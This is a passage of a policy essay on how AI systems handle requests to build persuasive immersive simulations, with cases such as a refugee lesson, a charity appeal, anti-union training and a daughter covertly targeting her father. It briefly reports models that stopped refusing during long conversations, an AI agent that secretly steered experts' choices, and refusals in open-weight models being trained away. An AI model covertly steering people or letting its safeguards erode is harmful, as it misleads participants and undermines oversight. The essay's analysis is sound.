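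Lawmakers could also remove the condition of significant harm from the EU's ban on manipulation. The invented massacre might then be illegal as soon as it led a student to sign the petition. But much ordinary campaigning with AI might become illegal too, because courts would have only the vague line between manipulation and lawful persuasion to rely on. It would be safer to start with compulsory settings. Lawmakers could require schools and employers to keep the original request for a simulation and the odds built into its choices, and to show both to parents or staff who ask. This wouldn't prevent slant, but it would give people outside the simulation a way to find it.

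## How should an AI system answer a request to build one?

People who want an AI system to build a simulation have to describe it before anyone goes through it, so the system can catch a slanted plan sooner than a parent or a court can. The system should usually build what they ask for and explain any changes it makes. It should decline if the plan works only because participants don't know that someone is trying to change their minds, or if the aim is to make them believe something false.

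### What providers tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets rules for how its models should behave. The company reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has detailed examples about persuasion. Those examples are probably still a good guide, because Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new Spec similar to the old one in practice, with the same "red lines".

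Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company generally prefers to give Claude good values and judgement instead of strict rules, so more depends on how the model interprets a situation. A separate usage policy covers what customers may do with Claude.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Argue one side | Yes, if the user asks for that side | Yes, and this doesn't count as lying |
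| Persuade people about politics | Yes for a broad audience, no for a chosen person or group | Yes, but no deception and no targeting of voters |
| Play a character | Yes, without having to be objective | Yes, but Claude never denies being an AI to someone who sincerely asks |
| Influence the user | The model must have no agenda of its own | Only by fair means, such as emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant |
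| Manipulate somebody else | No "targeted or scaled" manipulation | Depends mainly on the likely harm |

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans impersonating people to deceive, making deceptive claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI-made content as purely human work. Google may, at its discretion, make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, which could help a teacher.

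All three companies object to deception in politics. They differ mainly in how they treat honest political persuasion aimed at particular people. In OpenAI's examples, a model may write a speech for an election candidate. It may not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use the economic worries of British 18-to-25-year-olds to stir up anger at the government. Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying content in general, but has since narrowed the ban to deceptive uses and the targeting of voters.

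In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments and information on subjects he cares about, but no arguments tailored to him. If it tailored them, anyone could pretend to be someone else and get a script for manipulating that person.

The refugee lesson is close to this line. "Show sixteen-year-olds how such journeys go" is an ordinary teaching request. A model that followed OpenAI's examples closely might refuse "Make sixteen-year-olds support higher admissions," because it names an age group and a political goal. The teacher's request contains a bit of both.

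### Where the rules run out

None of the three companies seems to have a rule for immersive simulations made to change minds. The nearest is OpenAI's rule, in its *Model Release Notes*, that its models should refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with users aged 13 to 17. If the students type to ChatGPT themselves, the scene in which a guard shouts and searches the family might count as violent, even in a good lesson. The teacher, as an adult, could have the model write that scene and then read it aloud herself.

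The rules also barely cover participants who didn't make the request. If the teacher uses an app built on OpenAI's model, the app's maker counts as the developer and the student as the user, and the developer's instructions take priority. The model normally keeps the text of these instructions private, but under the October 2025 Spec it must not let them mislead the user unless the developer has marked them as confidential. The developer could therefore hide the app's aim from students by adding a line that marks the instructions as confidential. In the British experiment described earlier, telling participants the chatbot's aim halved its influence.

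If the teacher prints the story and hands it out, the students aren't users. The value of care in the new Spec may cover them, since it includes attending to the circumstances of people the model's work affects. But that value is general, so the model would still have to infer that thirty students will experience a story only the teacher requested.

Slant is another gap. OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering people, but only forbids the model to do this for an agenda of its own. That doesn't cover a teacher who wants every guard to be brutal, because the agenda is hers and the model may write fiction without being objective. Under a more useful test in Anthropic's constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. To apply this test to the lesson, the system would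 check whether the teacher could put the reason for each scene in her notice to parents.

### How well models follow the rules

In April 2026, Anthropic reported testing its models on 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, so excessive refusal doesn't seem to be a problem for ordinary political writing.

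The models did worse in longer exchanges. When Anthropic simulated multi-turn attempts to get help with influence operations, the two models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. Stokel-Walker (2026) also reports in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* that an older Claude model stopped refusing during a long conversation.

An hour of role-play is also a long conversation. The participant usually isn't trying to break any rules, but after forty minutes of playing a smuggler, a model has a lot of smuggler's dialogue in its context and only a few lines about accuracy at the start. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a character becomes less accurate over such a session, or whether models wrongly refuse teachers who ask for frightening scenes. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for falsehoods while three rival models complied,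 so the results of both tests would probably differ between models. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

A model can also influence people when refusal isn't an issue. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes an Anthropic study in which human experts worked with an AI agent that secretly leaned one way. They followed its lean 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The task had fairly low stakes and little to do with values, and Lasser suspects people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. But students who let a friendly guide suggest their next move are in a similar position. If the model tends to portray border guards as brutal, it could skew thirty stories that way without any instruction from the teacher.

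### What to ask first

An AI system can build most simulations without asking questions first. If someone wants to play a pirate for an hour, the system should let them. Questions are worth the delay when other people will take part, or when the requester wants to change somebody's beliefs.

OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse a possibly illicit request. That is sensible, because a dishonest person will lie and an honest one will feel accused. The system can ask about the design instead:

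- Who will go through this, and how old are they?
- What will they know beforehand?
- Can they stop, and what happens if they do?
- Which parts need to match the real world?

An honest requester has to settle these points anyway, and the answers change what the system builds. If a requester insists that participants not know the simulation's purpose, the system can decide how to respond without asking whether she means harm.

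### A man who wants to test his own view

The man who suspects he is unfair to refugees is requesting a simulation for himself, so the system can start almost at once. It should first ask whether he wants to feel more strongly what he already believes or to find out whether he is wrong.

If he wants to find out, one moving story is a poor test. The system could take him through the family's journey and then an evening shift at the overcrowded clinic in the border town. Beforehand, it could ask him to write down what he thinks and what would change his mind. Afterwards, it could show him his answer beside the official figures.

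Suppose the user mentions that he has just lost his job. A model that followed the example of the father with two daughters would not build a political argument around the job loss. He doesn't lose much by this, though it seems overcautious for an adult who has asked for the experience. The system can still set the story in a town like his and let him bring up his job if he wants to.

If a user asks for a simulation with invented evidence that all refugees are honest, the system should decline that version and offer to use real evidence, including any the user won't like.

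### A history teacher

The system should build the simulation for the teacher of the refugee lesson. It should ask her what the students will know, and offer to draft a notice like the one described earlier if she hasn't written one. It should base the odds of getting a visa on official figures and tell her where it couldn't find any. It should also suggest keeping the worst violence offstage. She can still hope the students will become more sympathetic, as long as she tells them so.

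Suppose the teacher comes back next term and asks for a simulation of a German town on 1 April 1933, when Nazi stormtroopers stood outside Jewish shops to enforce a boycott. Her students will play customers deciding whether to go in. If the stormtrooper at the door is a raving fool, they may conclude that only fools went along with the boycott. The system should make him plausible, and it could take his lines from slogans of the time and give the teacher the source of each.

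OpenAI lets a model quote a short piece of propaganda for teaching only if it labels the quotation and explains the harm. In a simulation, the explanation has to come after the scene, but it shouldn't be left until the following week. The system should decline to write a new, polished speech against Jews for the stormtrooper, because a student could post it online without the lesson. It should also advise against casting a student as the stormtrooper, since people can persuade themselves by arguing for a position.

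### A charity's experience for donors

A charity that feeds children asks an AI system to build a simulation in which supporters spend ten minutes with Leila, an eight-year-old AI character in a drought-stricken village, and then see a donation page. Donors expect a charity to move them, and sadness is a fitting response to hunger. The system should ask whether Leila represents a real child and what a donation pays for, and then build the simulation.

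If she is a composite of several children, the experience should make that clear before the donation page, and those children's families should have agreed. The village should also include capable adults, because visitors can easily come away thinking that nobody there can do anything without them.

The system should have someone other than Leila ask for the money, such as a narrator who makes the appeal after she has left the scene. If Leila begs the donor by name, he has to refuse a child to her face, and he may pay to escape the moment. Any claim such as "£10 feeds a child for a week" should match the charity's actual spending.

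The charity might then ask for an ending in which Leila dies if the donor gives nothing. The system should decline, because no real child's life depends on whether that donor gives. It should also decline to use the charity's records to find out which donors have lost a child.

### An employer's compulsory training

A warehouse company's staff will vote next month on whether to join a union. The company asks an AI system for two simulations that all staff must complete. In one, a supervisor practises responding when a packer reports harassment. In the other, workers at a friendly warehouse vote to join a union, the organiser turns out to be a liar, and the warehouse closes.

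The first request is for ordinary job training, so the system should build the simulation with a packer who is sometimes upset, vague or partly wrong, as real people are. Afterwards, the system can report whether each supervisor followed the procedure, without handing over the transcripts.

The system should decline the second request as described. The staff can't leave, their employer pays them, and the story presents one possible outcome as the natural one. The company has a right to argue its case, so the system could help write an open letter under the company's name, with accurate figures on what happened at comparable warehouses. It could also build a voluntary simulation of wage negotiations in which staff play both sides and the warehouse survives about as often as real warehouses do.

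An honest manager may find this irritating, particularly if she knows of a warehouse that did close after such a vote. She could describe that closure in the letter, where her staff can check it.

### A daughter who wants to change her father's politics

A woman asks for an interactive story for her father, who loves westerns. She describes his loneliness since he retired and his pride in his army service. She wants the characters to lead him away from his political party over several weeks, and she insists that he think it is only a game.

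The system should decline her request. Her plan closely resembles the letter to the neighbour in OpenAI's examples, and it would be wrong even if every political fact in the western were true. Her father can't weigh an argument against his party if he doesn't know he is hearing one. She is also using things he probably told her in confidence.

She may have a good reason to worry. Perhaps her father has begun to repeat dangerous medical claims he heard from a politician. In that case, she needs something she can say to him openly, and the system can help her find reliable sources and practise a calm conversation. While it plays her father, it should help her listen and explain herself, and avoid helping her work out which of his fears to press on.

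The AI system could also write a western for both of them, with a card that reads, "I'd like to argue about politics with you, and this seemed more fun than doing it over dinner." They could each play the rancher in one chapter and the railway man in the next.

### How characters should behave

Once the simulation starts, the participant deals with characters whose lines nobody has checked. A border guard can be invented, but if he quotes the price of a visa, the price should be right. If the system doesn't know the price, it's better for the guard to say "more than you've got" than to make up a number.

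Some characters have to lie. The smuggler's claim that visa applications always fail belongs in the story, provided that somebody corrects it afterwards. As it writes, the system should therefore list every claim a character makes about the real world and note whether it is true. With a list for each student, the teacher could find the false claims in thirty different stories without reading them all.

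Characters should also answer challenges fairly. If a student asks the guard why he treats families this way, he should give the reasons a real guard might give, perhaps that he found a forged passport yesterday and lost a week's pay. He should keep his answer short and let her reply, and she should sometimes win the argument when she makes a good point.

Deciding when the system should step out of character is harder. "Are you real?" could be part of the story or a sincere question. Stepping out unnecessarily interrupts the simulation for a few seconds, but staying in character when the question is sincere may leave the student believing that she is talking to a refugee. So when in doubt, the system should step out, tell her that it is an AI system and offer to continue. It should handle "Does this really happen?" the same way.

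If a participant asks "What are you trying to make me think?", the system should tell her the requester's aim. If the requester wants to keep that aim confidential, the system should say at the design stage that it won't run the simulation on those terms. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule on developers' instructions, but people have more reason to ask the question of a simulation meant to change beliefs than of a customer-service chatbot.

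The simulation should stop the first time the student tries to exit. No character should pressure her to stay, whether by pleading or, like a little brother in the story, by crying when she reaches for the "stop" button. If she is distressed, the system should end the story but keep talking with her. OpenAI tells its models not to change the subject or quit when someone talks about their mental health. In a classroom, the system should also alert the teacher, if the student knows that it will.

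The closing account should describe the path this student took through the simulation. It might tell her that the bus station was invented, that the visa fee was correct, that any driver she chose would have cheated her, and that the smuggler lied twice. It should also state what the requester asked for. The system should produce the account from its list of claims, because a model that reconstructs a long conversation from scratch may make new mistakes.

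### Voices, video and memory

In a voiced simulation, the participant has no text to reread, and a character can influence her by sounding close to tears. When the system steps out of character, it could signal this with a short sound and a flat, neutral tone. The October 2025 Spec limits OpenAI's models to preset voices, though they can vary tone and pace. They therefore couldn't give a widower his late wife's voice, but some companies sell cloned voices. A system that can clone voices should at least refuse to use hers to pressure him.

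A student might save a twelve-second clip of the guard tipping out her bag and post it without explanation, and strangers might take it for news. When the system shows invented abuse, it should avoid real uniforms and recognisable faces, and keep a visible mark in the picture showing that it is simulated. A real border force could fairly complain if its badge appeared in a video of abuse that never happened.

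Memory makes a simulation more personal. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec tells models to use remembered information about a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and to work it in silently or naturally where possible. This is helpful for a detail such as the user being vegetarian, but silent use is a bad idea in a simulation meant to persuade. The system should therefore show participants beforehand which memories it will use and let them remove any.

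The system might also store what moved a student last time. If the data showed that she gives in when a child cries, it could include a crying child in every session. A tutor may remember that a student confuses asylum with immigration, but the system shouldn't keep a record of which feelings make her agree.

Some simulations can act outside the app, for instance by having the story's missing uncle text the student's real phone at night. OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when someone describes the task as a simulation. A text asking for help at two in the morning would really wake the student, even though the uncle is fictional. The system should keep the story inside the lesson unless the student has agreed to receive messages outside it.

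### What the rules can't do

A requester can lie. The daughter could ask for a western with a likeable railway man and never mention her father, and the system would write it, as it should. People have always given their relatives novels in the hope of changing their minds. Leaving her father out also removes most of what made the plan troubling, since the system can't use his loneliness if she hasn't mentioned it.

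A more determined requester could present the father's details as her own, or ask for the scenes one at a time in separate conversations. This is a good reason to build protections such as an exit and a closing account into every simulation about real controversies, whoever asks for it. These protections are almost no trouble for an honest teacher. A dishonest requester can cut them from a downloaded script, but they are harder to remove from a simulation that runs on the provider's system.

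Others object that this caution is paternalistic, and OpenAI partly shares that worry. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want models to judge instructions by their own idea of the good. The objection is strong when the requester is also the participant. If the man wants a harrowing, one-sided story for himself, the system can mention that it is one-sided and then write it.

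The argument for doing what the requester asks is much weaker when the requester chooses for others. Letting the warehouse company order any simulation it wants doesn't make the packers freer, and may leave them with less freedom. Because the system will sometimes misjudge this, it should tell the requester what it has changed or left out, so that she can argue with it or go elsewhere. Making the guard kinder than she asked without telling her would be a small deception.

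Artists have a different objection, that a play about a family fleeing a war would be worse if it stopped to give the government's position. The system shouldn't require balance within a scene, and OpenAI's rule on fiction doesn't require it either. An author who sells an interactive story to adults as fiction also doesn't need to include visa statistics. The teacher's case is different because she wants her students to learn facts from the story and they have to attend. Even so, the correction can come after the story ends, and the guard can stay as frightening as the author likes.

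Finally, a requester can avoid all these rules by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Such models are usually trained to refuse some requests, but people can train that away. The daughter could have her western within days if she or a friend had the skill. Refusals by the large providers therefore mainly stop people who are in a hurry or only half convinced. That probably includes many worried relatives, and some of them may need only the offer of something better. If the daughter goes ahead anyway, her father's best protection is someone who asks him what he has been playing.
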